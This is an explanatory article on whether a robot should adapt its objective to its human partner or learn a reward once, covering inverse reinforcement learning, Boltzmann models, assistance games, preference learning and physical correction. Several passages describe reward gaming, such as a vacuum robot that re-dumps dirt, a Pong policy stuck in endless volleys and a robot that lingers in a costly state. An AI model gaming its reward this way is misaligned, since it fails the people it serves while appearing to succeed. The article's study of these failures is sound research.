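# Should a robot change its objective to match its human partner? Adapting during interaction versus learning a reward once

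## What a robot's objective is and which part of it can change

In human–robot interaction, a robot's objective is the rule its software uses to rank outcomes and choose what to do next. An engineer can write the rule by hand, or the robot can learn it from human data. In either case, the objective can stay fixed once the robot starts working with a particular person, or it can change as the person's actions reveal what they want. "Changing its objective" may mean that the robot adopts its partner's priorities or only that it improves its estimate of them, and these require different engineering.

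### Rewards, weights and two routes for a drink

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, what it is holding and where the person stands. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. A *reward function* gives outcomes or actions a numerical score. The robot searches for the policy with the highest total score over time, often counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. Saying that a robot wants something means only that its reward function gives that thing a high score.

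Many reward functions are weighted sums. The designer lists the *features* of an outcome that matter, such as speed or safety, and a *reward weight* for each feature says how much it counts. Take a robot that has to carry a drink to someone. It can go by a short route, with risk 10 and time 2, or by a long one, with risk 0 and time 8. The units are arbitrary and higher is worse. A single weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much risk matters compared with time:

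reward = −w × risk − (1 − w) × time

The short route scores −2 − 8w and the long route scores −8 + 8w. They tie at w = 0.375, and the long route is better above that. A person whose w is 0.2 would therefore prefer to get the drink quickly, while one whose w is 0.7 would prefer that the robot go round. The room and the routes are the same for both people, so the robot cannot choose the right route from information about the room alone.

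*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward of the same shape for a robot that advises a person searching a town for threats. At each site, the person can walk straight in, which is quick, or first deploy an armored robot, which is slower but gives protection. The reward has one weight for damage to the person's health and another for lost time. In the model of the person, the two weights add up to 1.

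A reward like this can be wrong in two ways. The weights w may be wrong, which the robot can correct using new evidence about the person. The list of features may also lack something the person cares about, such as noise, and no value of w can fix that.

### Reading a reward from behaviour

Hardly anyone could state their own w as a number, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers it from what people do. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function, whereas IRL assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it and described its main difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example,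 a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. To choose among these reward functions, the paper used a rule of thumb, preferring the one under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

A robot can consider many possible goals or reward weights for a person at once. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to them, and its *prior* is its belief before it has observed the person. When the person acts, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the goals or weights under which that action was likely.

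That step needs a model of how a person with given weights would act. Perfect optimisation is a poor candidate, because a single slip by the person would then rule out the truth for good. Most of the work described here uses a *Boltzmann-rational human* instead, a model of a person who picks better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

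P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Q(a), the value of action a, is the total reward the person can expect from taking a and acting well afterwards, calculated with the weights under consideration. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the model approaches a person who only ever takes the best action, choosing at random if several tie. Between these extremes, the relative odds of two actions depend on β and the difference in their values. If one action is worth 2 points more than another, the person is about 7 times as likely to choose it at β = 1, about 1.2 times as likely at β = 0.1, and about 400 times as likely at β = 3. β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving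 β leaves the predictions unchanged.

Economists and psychologists used the exponential form to model human choice long before roboticists did. This history explains the form's popularity but is a weaker reason to use it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derived the form by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by a fixed amount on average. The distribution that adds no further assumptions is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The derivation shows what an engineer who knows only the average size of a person's errors should predict, but it does not show that real people err this way.

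Jeon and colleagues also showed that the formula can cover many kinds of behaviour. A demonstration counts as a choice among all the movements the person could have shown, and a push on the robot's arm as a choice among all the pushes they could have given. Pressing the off switch is a choice between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on with what it was about to do. The robot can infer from the press that stopping was probably better by the person's own weights. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the set of options the person had in mind, and that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference.

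Standard IRL also assumes that Q(a) is the value the action would have if the person were working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this imagined person a "solipsistic" expert. Someone working beside a robot may well act differently, perhaps choosing a movement because it makes their goal obvious, and a robot that interprets every movement as if the person were alone will miss the hint.

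### Four designs

Four robot designs differ in what the robot maximises and what its partner's behaviour can change.

| Design | What the robot maximises | What the partner's actions can change |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed reward | A reward function that an engineer wrote | Nothing in the objective |
| Fixed reward learning | A reward function learned from human data before deployment | Nothing in the objective after deployment |
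| Value adaptation | The current estimate of the partner's reward, adopted as the robot's own | The reward function itself |
| Permanent aim of serving the person | The partner's reward, whatever it turns out to be | Only the belief about that reward |

A robot with a programmed reward may still respond to the person in front of it, for example by steering around them, but the person's actions cannot change how the robot scores the result. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the danger of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised that when a machine acts too fast or too irrevocably for anyone to interrupt, "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into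 it is the one we really desire. A standard AI textbook gives the household example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, and so gets the most reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again indefinitely.

Fixed reward learning bases the reward function on human data instead of an engineer's guess. People demonstrate a task or compare two attempts at it, an algorithm fits a reward function to what they did, and that function stays fixed once the robot is deployed. Chatbot developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they fit a reward function to human ratings and then train the assistant to score well on it. If the people who supplied the robot's data had an average w of 0.3, the robot will take the short route for everyone, including a customer whose w is 0.7 and who repeatedly signals it to take the long one.

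Value adaptation lets the waving count. The robot watches its partner, re-estimates the weights as it goes, and puts the new estimate in place of its own. The clearest specimen is in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, an experimental comparison from 2023 (*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment*)

Three strategies differ in how the robot treats the person's reward. One robot never learns and assumes that the person's reward is the same as its own. Another learns the person's reward and uses it to predict what they will do, but keeps optimising its original reward. The "adaptive learner" learns the person's reward and adopts it. The second strategy shows that an engineer can design a robot to learn what someone wants without making that the robot's objective.

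A robot whose permanent aim is to serve the person never changes its objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea its usual form, a game in which the person and robot share the person's reward but only the person knows it. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Wiener's article had already described a simpler machine with a fixed aim and adjustable parts. Checkers programs of the day always aimed to win, but they paused between games to reconsider how much weight to give each factor on the board, based on which games they had won.

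For years this design was used only in very small problems, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible houses they want. In one episode the assistant builds the walls too tall. The player breaks a single block, and the assistant works out the right height and removes the other extra blocks. The player's correction changes the assistant's estimate of the house but not its reward function, which scores progress towards the house the player wants.

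The person's preferences can change too, and the standard forms of the designs differ in how well they allow for it. The 2016 game treats the person's reward as static, so the robot takes any surprising behavior as evidence about a reward that was the same all along. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference differ from one round to the next. If a partner was in a hurry yesterday and is cautious today, a robot built on the static version would have to infer one set of priorities somewhere between the two.

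### The robot that should not want coffee

Value adaptation is easy to confuse with a permanent aim of service, because in both cases the robot watches the person and changes what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example about coffee. A robot could use IRL to learn from people's behaviour, especially in the morning, that they want coffee. If it then adopted the learned reward as its own, it would want coffee for itself, when its owner would like it to make coffee for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this flaw obvious and easy to fix. They give the robot the fixed objective of optimising reward for the human, which it gets better at as it learns what the reward is.

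The coffee example is slightly unfair to value adaptation as engineers practise it, because the problem it raises depends on whose coffee the reward function refers to. If the reward is for "I have coffee", its meaning changes when the robot copies it from the person. A reward for "the person has coffee" keeps its meaning, and a robot that adopts it will make coffee for the person. The robot that advises on searching a town has a reward of this second kind. When it adopts a cautious partner's high weight on health, the weight still applies to the partner's health. The coffee example is therefore a good reason to check what the features refer to before copying any weights, but it is not by itself an argument against copying them.

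### When the two behave alike, and when they part

Once the features refer to the right person, the two designs often produce the same actions. They do when the robot is certain of the weights, and they can when it is very unsure but will never learn more. In the second case, as Russell points out, the robot can average the reward over its belief and treat the result as a definite objective. If the reward is a weighted sum, the expected reward of any outcome is the reward computed with the average weight. A robot that has adopted w = 0.5 will therefore rank outcomes the same way as a robot serving a person whose w is unknown but averages 0.5 under the robot's belief.

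The equivalence fails when the robot could still get more evidence. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its owner wanting coffee and 0.4 to tea. The right drink scores 1 point, the wrong one scores 0, and asking loses 0.1 points because it takes time. If the robot aims to serve the owner, making coffee straight away has an expected score of 0.6. Asking first guarantees the right drink and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot asks. Now suppose the robot adopts the averaged reward as its own, so that coffee is worth 0.6 and tea 0.4. Making coffee straight away still scores 0.6, but asking first scores at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, because the owner's answer can't change what each drink is worth to the robot. The robot therefore makes coffee without asking.

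If the owner calls out "tea", the adapting robot will revise its reward and make tea. But its calculation gives no value to the chance of being told, so it has no reason to ask, or to wait and see which cup the owner takes down. An engineer can add a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80%", and the two robots may then be hard to tell apart in a kitchen. But someone has to choose that threshold, and the right figure depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is part of what the robot does not know. The robot that aims to serve gets its threshold from its own calculation. In the example above, it stops asking once it is more than 90% sure, and it would go on asking for longer if a wrong drink did more harm. This takes more computation, because the robot has to plan over everything it might yet find out.

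## Learning an objective beforehand and keeping it fixed

A robot with a fixed objective doesn't have to compute updates to it during the interaction, because its developers finish the learning before it meets its partner. They fit a reward function to people's demonstrations or comparisons, then use a planning or reinforcement learning algorithm to search for a policy that scores well on it. They test the policy on cases they held back and then deploy it unchanged.

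### From demonstrations to weights

A driver's route is imperfect evidence of what the driver cares about, because drivers miss turns and change their minds. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted reward weights to such data in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described each path by its feature totals, such as miles of local road and number of left turns, and looked for a model whose average totals matched the drivers'. If the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of these features, a model that matches their average totals also achieves the same average reward, even if its weights are wrong.

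Many different mixtures of paths have the same average totals, however. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the matching allows and so adds no preference of its own. When each action has a certain outcome, it has this form:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) lists the feature totals and θ lists the reward weights. The path's reward is the weighted sum θ · f(path), and Z(θ) is the sum of the exponential over all paths.

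The formula applies the Boltzmann-rational model of a human to whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good, and two of them share their first turn. An action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets 50% and the two that share a turn get 25% each. The whole-path model gives each route a third.

To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

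L(θ) = Σ log P(demonstrated path | θ)

The slope of this function is the difference between the demonstrators' average feature totals and those the model predicts. If people take less risk than the model predicts, the algorithm increases the penalty on risk and compares again. When each action has only one possible outcome, the function has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

In the example of the robot with the drink, suppose a person takes the long route on 70% of trips, so their average risk is 3 and their average time is 6.2. At w = 0.375 the two routes tie, so the model predicts each half the time, for an average risk of 5 and an average time of 5. The algorithm therefore raises w to about 0.43, where the model also predicts the long route 70% of the time.

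Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips. They then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 other trips and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took. On average, the two routes shared 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route, so the weights reflected something about taxi drivers' choices besides speed. But on nearly half the trips, the prediction missed more than a tenth of the driver's route.

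These drivers were just doing their jobs. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them may demonstrate differently, and game models of apprenticeship, which have a teaching phase followed by an acting phase, allow for that.

### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody can demonstrate a backflip on behalf of a one-legged robot, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their reward function was a neural network, which needs no list of features from the designer. The network scores every moment of a clip, and the totals R1 and R2 for the two clips predict the person's choice:

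P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with β = 1 and two clips to choose from. Training adjusts the network to minimise −Σ log P(the choice the person made), which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. People make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

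On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to train a robot to perform nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

A reward learned only from a policy's early behaviour can fail as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons during training, so that the judgements covered the policy's new behaviour. In one test, they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, supplied by a program that knew the true score. On the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless volleys. The early clips had taught the network only part of the true reward, and the policy then moved into situations those clips did not cover. A developer should therefore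 freeze the reward only after training it together with the policy. Even then, the robot may encounter situations in deployment that nobody has judged.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The Boltzmann model predicts that people whose reward is constant, whether zero or any other value, choose at random, so a person who reliably takes the long route is evidence against such a reward. Other ambiguities of this sort would remain even with more data.

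Suppose first that the person is a perfect optimiser and always takes the long route. Every w above 0.375 explains this equally well. In a second room, the short route has a risk of only 4 and everything else is the same, so the routes tie at w = 0.6. A robot that learned w = 0.4 will take the short route there and one that learned w = 0.8 will take the long route, although both take the long route in the first room.

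Occasional mistakes do not determine w unless the rationality parameter, β, is known. For the person who takes the long route 70% of the time, the estimate of w = 0.43 assumed that β was 1. The same behaviour gives w = 0.90 if β is 0.1, and w = 0.38 if β is 10. The person might be very cautious but careless about acting on that caution, or nearly indifferent between the routes but precise in acting on a slight preference. Trips in this one room cannot distinguish these two cases.

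Some changes to a reward do no harm. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy as it was, and so does adding a constant to every step, provided that the robot cannot make the task longer or shorter. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified another harmless change, now called potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′:

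new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Suppose γ is 1 and the robot earns 10 points for delivering the drink. To encourage it to leave the kitchen, its developers give the hall a potential of 3 and everywhere else 0. The robot then gains 3 points on entering the hall and loses 3 on leaving it, so a complete delivery still earns 10 and pacing in and out of the hall earns nothing. If the developers had rewarded entering without penalizing leaving, the robot could have kept collecting points by pacing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any change to the reward beyond rescaling and potential shaping can lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

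In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function each kind of data cannot reveal, even in unlimited amounts. They found that comparisons from a person who makes Boltzmann-type errors reveal more than comparisons from a person who makes none. Error-free comparisons show only which of two clips is better. A person who makes Boltzmann-type errors mixes up two clips more often when they are close in value, so the error rate also shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues note that this depends heavily on people erring in exactly the assumed way.

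If the environment stays the same, most of the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless, because all the rewards that fit the data recommend the same behaviour. The ambiguity can cause mistakes when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose a person carries drinks quickly in a building where doing so causes a spill one time in ten. A delivered drink is worth 10 points to them and a spilled one costs 10, so carrying quickly is worth 8 on average. Carrying slowly never causes a spill and is worth 6. A second reward function also gives 6 points for carrying slowly, but gives 8 for carrying quickly whether or not the drink spills. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour in this building, so the robot can't tell from watching the person which one is theirs. In a building with uneven floors, where half the quick trips end in a spill, carrying quickly is worth 0 to the person on average,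 so they slow down. A robot that had learned the second reward and kept it fixed would still carry drinks quickly, because that reward ignores spills.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a learning method relies only on how good each action is on average, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as in the drink example. It also suggests collecting direct comparisons between clips with and without a spill, which would expose the second reward function. Demonstrations from several buildings could also expose it.

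Comparisons have their own weakness, because people may prefer a clip for where it is heading. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, showed that if people judge single steps by the future they expect as well as the immediate reward, the standard fitting procedure learns each state's value instead of its reward, so the robot earns reward just for being in a promising position.

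They built a three-state example in which this is disastrous. The robot usually has to wait a long time in a neutral state, then passes through an unpleasant intermediate state that costs 1 point and reaches a goal worth a large reward. If the goal is worth 20 points and the wait averages 100 steps, the whole cycle earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1, staying there seems to earn 1 point per step, about five times what the cycle seems to earn, so the robot stays. By the person's own reward, it then loses a point every step, the worst possible result.

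### Reading a designer's reward as evidence

Engineers who write a reward by hand face the same gap, since they too have only certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The robot assumes that the designer chose weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment where they expected to use it:

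P(written weights | intended weights w\*) ∝ exp(β × w\* · φ)

Here φ lists the average feature totals that a robot with the written weights produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing those weights. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives a belief about w\*. In one approximation, the robot runs maximum-entropy IRL as if it had watched β demonstrations with feature totals φ.

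In the running example, a robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer tests it on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. Any weight on lava, whether a large penalty or a bonus, would have produced the same behaviour in training. The written reward therefore gives no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as it was under its prior.

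That uncertainty is useful only if the robot takes it into account when planning. Suppose driving through lava instead of around it saves 4 points of travel, and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. In the worst case, crossing scores −10 + 4 = −6 compared with the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

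If a robot plans for the worst case, its designer has to fix a reference point for the features, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan has the best worst case, even though it leaves the best average plan unchanged. Setting zero at the typical feature totals from training worked best in the trials.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that followed the reward exactly as written went into the lava substantially more often than robots that used inverse reward design. The advantage also appeared in a harder version where the robot had no label for lava and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

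No human designers took part in the experiment; the researchers set the written rewards themselves or drew them at random. The robot was also as cautious about good surprises as bad ones, so it would avoid something unfamiliar even if it was valuable, such as a pot of gold. Still, the method shows that a robot can keep a fixed objective while being uncertain about the true reward. It works out its belief before deployment and doesn't have to change it in response to its partner.

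### The case for a frozen objective

An engineer can examine a fixed objective before anyone depends on it. Ziebart and colleagues could express their learned weights as seconds of driving time, with a value for each kind of turn, a value for each mile of each kind of road, and 1.4 seconds for every road segment. A transport planner who saw that left turns added no time would know that something had gone wrong. Examining the objective is harder when the reward is a neural network, as in Christiano and colleagues' work, because there is no such list of times to read.

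A robot can be tested whether or not its objective is fixed, but the results stay relevant for longer if it is. The results from the 7,403 test trips apply to the model that a company would install in its cars. If the model kept learning from each driver, they would apply only to its first day, and the company would also have to test how it learns. A fixed objective also helps people who work beside the robot. After watching a robot arm for a week, a warehouse worker can predict what it will do the next week in the same conditions.

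A frozen objective also can't drift in response to the partner's behavior. If the owner rushes one morning, the drink robot will not start giving less weight to spills. A child who keeps pushing it down the short corridor for fun will not change w, and neither will a supervisor who wants it to take more risks to save time. But this protection begins only at deployment. The people who supplied the demonstrations had the influence over the objective that later partners lack, and with the taxi drivers the result was a single set of weights for 25 people.

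These advantages follow from keeping the weights fixed, so no experiment is needed to establish them. They are strongest when one robot does one job in familiar surroundings, and when people mostly agree on how to do it.

### What happens when the person has a preference

People often disagree about how to do a job even when they agree about the result. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), a set of simulated tests, measures the method and the result separately. A robot arm has to complete a household task, such as putting a mug on a plate, while respecting a preference stated in the prompt. *Motion* preferences concern the path, such as "keep away from stove". *Skill* preferences concern technique, such as picking a mug up by its handle. *User profile* preferences affect which object to use, such as a red one.

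Success is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. The preference score is the average grade across trials. Each trial gets 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well the robot respected the preference, and 0 if it failed the task. A score of 25% could mean that the robot fully respected the preference in a quarter of trials and earned 0 in the rest, or that it earned ¼ in every trial.

Li and colleagues tested six policies that had not been trained on preferences. The most successful, Physical Intelligence's pi-0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks when there was no preference to follow. They then fine-tuned pi-0.5 on demonstrations that respected the preferences and tested it in both the training layouts and new ones.

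| Preference | Off the shelf: success | Off the shelf: preference score | Fine-tuned: success | Fine-tuned: preference score | Fine-tuned, new layouts: preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

In the motion and skill categories, the off-the-shelf policy almost always completed the task but mostly ignored how the person wanted it done. A developer who measured only task success would have thought the robot was nearly perfect. In the user profile category, the profile determines which object is correct, so a robot that ignored it usually failed the task too.

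These results show that training a robot beforehand to complete tasks does not by itself make it follow a preference, even one that a person has just stated. They do not directly test a frozen reward function. Pi-0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and text into arm movements, learned by imitating demonstrations and contains no explicit reward, so a low score cannot show that someone fitted the wrong reward weights. The preference was in the prompt, so the robot did not have to infer anything from a partner's behaviour. Li and colleagues also did not include a robot that adapts during the interaction, so the tests cannot show that one would do better.

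The fine-tuned scores partly support learning beforehand. Fine-tuning, which also finished before the tests began, raised the preference score from 37.9% to 82.5% across all categories. So developers can train a robot to follow preferences they foresee, at least in the layouts they train on. In new layouts, the overall score was 28.4%. For a fixed number of demonstrations, using more layouts helped more than using more examples per layout.

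Fine-tuning could also damage what the robot already did well. When Li and colleagues trained pi-0.5 on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, it completed only 52.3% of tasks that came without a preference. Mixing the two kinds of data kept that figure at 91.0%. Mixed training also helped when the robot had to infer the preference from the prompt, for example from a mention that the mug had just come out of the microwave rather than an instruction to use the handle. On such prompts, the preference score was 70.1% with mixed training and 42.6% with preference data alone. On motion preferences, however, mixed training lowered the score from 85.4% to 66.1%.

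Following two preferences at once was harder still. After pi-0.5 had learned two preferences separately, it scored 25% on following both together. The benchmark's 37 preferences make 666 possible pairs, some of them contradictory. A developer who wanted to cover the compatible pairs with demonstrations would have to record them before knowing which pair the next customer will ask for.

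## Updating the objective from what the partner does

A robot that learns during the interaction repeatedly acts, observes what the person does, updates its belief about their goal or reward weights, and replans with the new belief. The update is the same whether the robot then adopts the weights as its own or keeps the permanent aim of serving the person.

### One push, worked through

Suppose the robot with the drink considers only two kinds of person, a cautious one with w = 0.8 and a hurried one with w = 0.2. Most people in the building are in a hurry, so its prior gives the cautious type a probability of 0.2. The mean weight is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is below 0.375, the weight at which the two routes tie, so the robot starts on the short route. The person then pushes it onto the long one.

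Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would have pushed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The Boltzmann model supplies the probability of a push. To the cautious person, the long route is worth 6.8 points more than the short one, and to the hurried person it is worth 2.8 points less. With two options, the model becomes:

P(push to the long route) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × advantage of the long route))

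At β = 0.5, the update goes as follows.

| | Cautious (w = 0.8) | Hurried (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of this push | 0.968 | 0.198 |
| Product | 0.194 | 0.158 |
| New belief | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The mean weight is now about 0.53, so the robot chooses the long route from here on. How far one push moves this mean depends heavily on β, which the designer has to choose.

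| β | New belief in "cautious" | Mean w | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.367 | Short |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.53 | Long |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | Long |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.79 | Long |

At β = 0.1, the robot treats the push as mostly noise and needs a second one before it changes its route. At β = 2, a single push makes it 99% sure, even if the person only stumbled against it.

Pushes in opposite directions do not cancel out. If the person pushes the robot back to the short route on the next trip, the robot's belief in "cautious" falls from 0.55 to about 0.05 at β = 0.5, which is lower than it was before either push. A cautious person loses more by taking the wrong route than a hurried one does, so the model assigns a lower probability to a cautious person's mistake than to a hurried person's.

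In this model, leaving the robot alone on the short route is also a choice, so it counts as evidence that the person is in a hurry. That inference is too strong if pushing the robot takes effort, because people leave small faults uncorrected.

### Learning from a hand on the arm

A robot arm can be pushed in any direction at any moment, so its designer cannot list two options and two types of person. Most arms that work near people give way to a push, like a spring, and return to their original path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that this ignores useful information. If an arm carries a mug too high above the table and someone pushes it down, the push is evidence about the weights its objective should have had.

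They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's list of reward weights, θ. The person's reward also includes a penalty for their own effort. Solving the full problem takes far too long for an arm that has to respond while someone is holding it, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify. The robot keeps only its single most probable estimate of θ, and it converts each push into a whole path that the person presumably wanted:

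corrected path = planned path + μ A⁻¹ U

U contains the force of the push at the moment of contact and zero at every other moment. Multiplying by A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly along the path, so that the path bends instead of jumping at one point, and μ sets how far it bends. The robot then compares the feature totals Φ of the two paths:

new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

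If the corrected path has more of some feature than the planned one, the robot raises the weight on that feature. The rule comes from choosing weights to maximize how far the corrected path scores above the planned one, with a penalty for moving away from the initial weights. A larger α weakens the penalty, so each push changes the weights more.

Suppose the mug's height adds up to 10 along the planned path and 7 along the corrected one. With α = 0.1, the weight on height changes by 0.1 × (7 − 10) = −0.3. If the weight was 0 before, the robot now penalizes height and replans the rest of the trip lower down. The update also applies beyond the place where the person made the correction. For example, if someone pushes the arm away from one obstacle, it will keep further from the next one too.

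This robot formally has a fixed aim, to serve the person, whose true weights stay constant. In practice, it behaves more like a value adapter. It plans as if its latest estimate of those weights were certain, so it never pauses to find out more. It also learns nothing when the person doesn't push it, because the two paths are then identical.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup and began each task with a wrong objective: it ignored the cup's tilt, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way to pushes but did not learn. The researchers chose the correct objective themselves, demonstrated it, and asked participants to achieve it with as little pushing as possible.

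With the learning robot, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a path closer to the correct one. All three differences were significant at p < 0.0001 (F = 86.29 for force, 75.52 for time and 21.85 for the path). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, and its collaboration at 4.8 against 1.8. Ratings of how easy the robots were to anticipate did not differ significantly (4.7 against 4.9). One participant felt that a hard enough push sometimes made the learning robot "fall into another mode".

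The comparison favored learning. The other robot started with the wrong objective and could not correct it, so the study cannot show that learning beats a well-chosen fixed reward. The learning robot also had only two features to consider, speed and the one that was wrong, so it had few ways to misinterpret a push. The study does show that a few seconds of pushing contain enough information to correct a task already under way.

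With more features, the robot can more easily misread a push. Someone who pushes the mug down may also tip it slightly. If the total tilt rises from 1 to 2, the update adds 0.1 to the weight on tilt, and the robot learns to favor tilting the coffee. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to assume that the person means to change one feature at a time. The robot picks the feature that the push most probably targeted, roughly the one that changed most, and updates only that weight. In the example, it would learn about height and ignore tilt. The person can still correct tilt with another push. But if the accidental change is the larger one, the robot picks the wrong feature. Other robots check how well any of their weights could explain a push, and learn less when none explains it well.

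### Treating every signal as a choice

People reveal what they want by pushing the robot, but also by giving instructions, praising, complaining or reaching for the off switch. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as Boltzmann-rational choices. To do this, an engineer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this second step *grounding*, and it is needed because a reward function can score a path but not a sentence. The Boltzmann formula then uses the average reward of each option's behaviour.

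| What the person does | What they could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the arm | Any other push | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction the robot understands | Any path that stays off the rug, all equally likely |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | The behaviour the person had expected instead |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Left the room in some other state | Whatever people did before the robot arrived that left the carpet clean |

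People judge a robot against what they expected of it, so a decent performance can still earn a punishment if they were hoping for better. Scoring praise as +1 and punishment as −1 ignores those expectations. Jeon and colleagues instead take a punishment to mean only that the expected behaviour was better than the actual one.

When several signals arrive, the robot can multiply their likelihoods together, provided each depends only on the reward. This doesn't work when the person can choose which kind of signal to give. If someone switches the robot off when they could have pushed it, that choice also gives information about the pushes. Jeon and colleagues add a first stage to the model, in which the person chooses between kinds of feedback, also with Boltzmann errors.

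The test used a simulated grid with a goal and lava. In one layout, every push would have sent the robot through lava, so switching it off was the best option. A robot that took the unused pushes into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a push was better than switching off, and the robot could infer from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. It then did better in new environments than a robot that considered only the feedback it received. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person chose between kinds of feedback at random.

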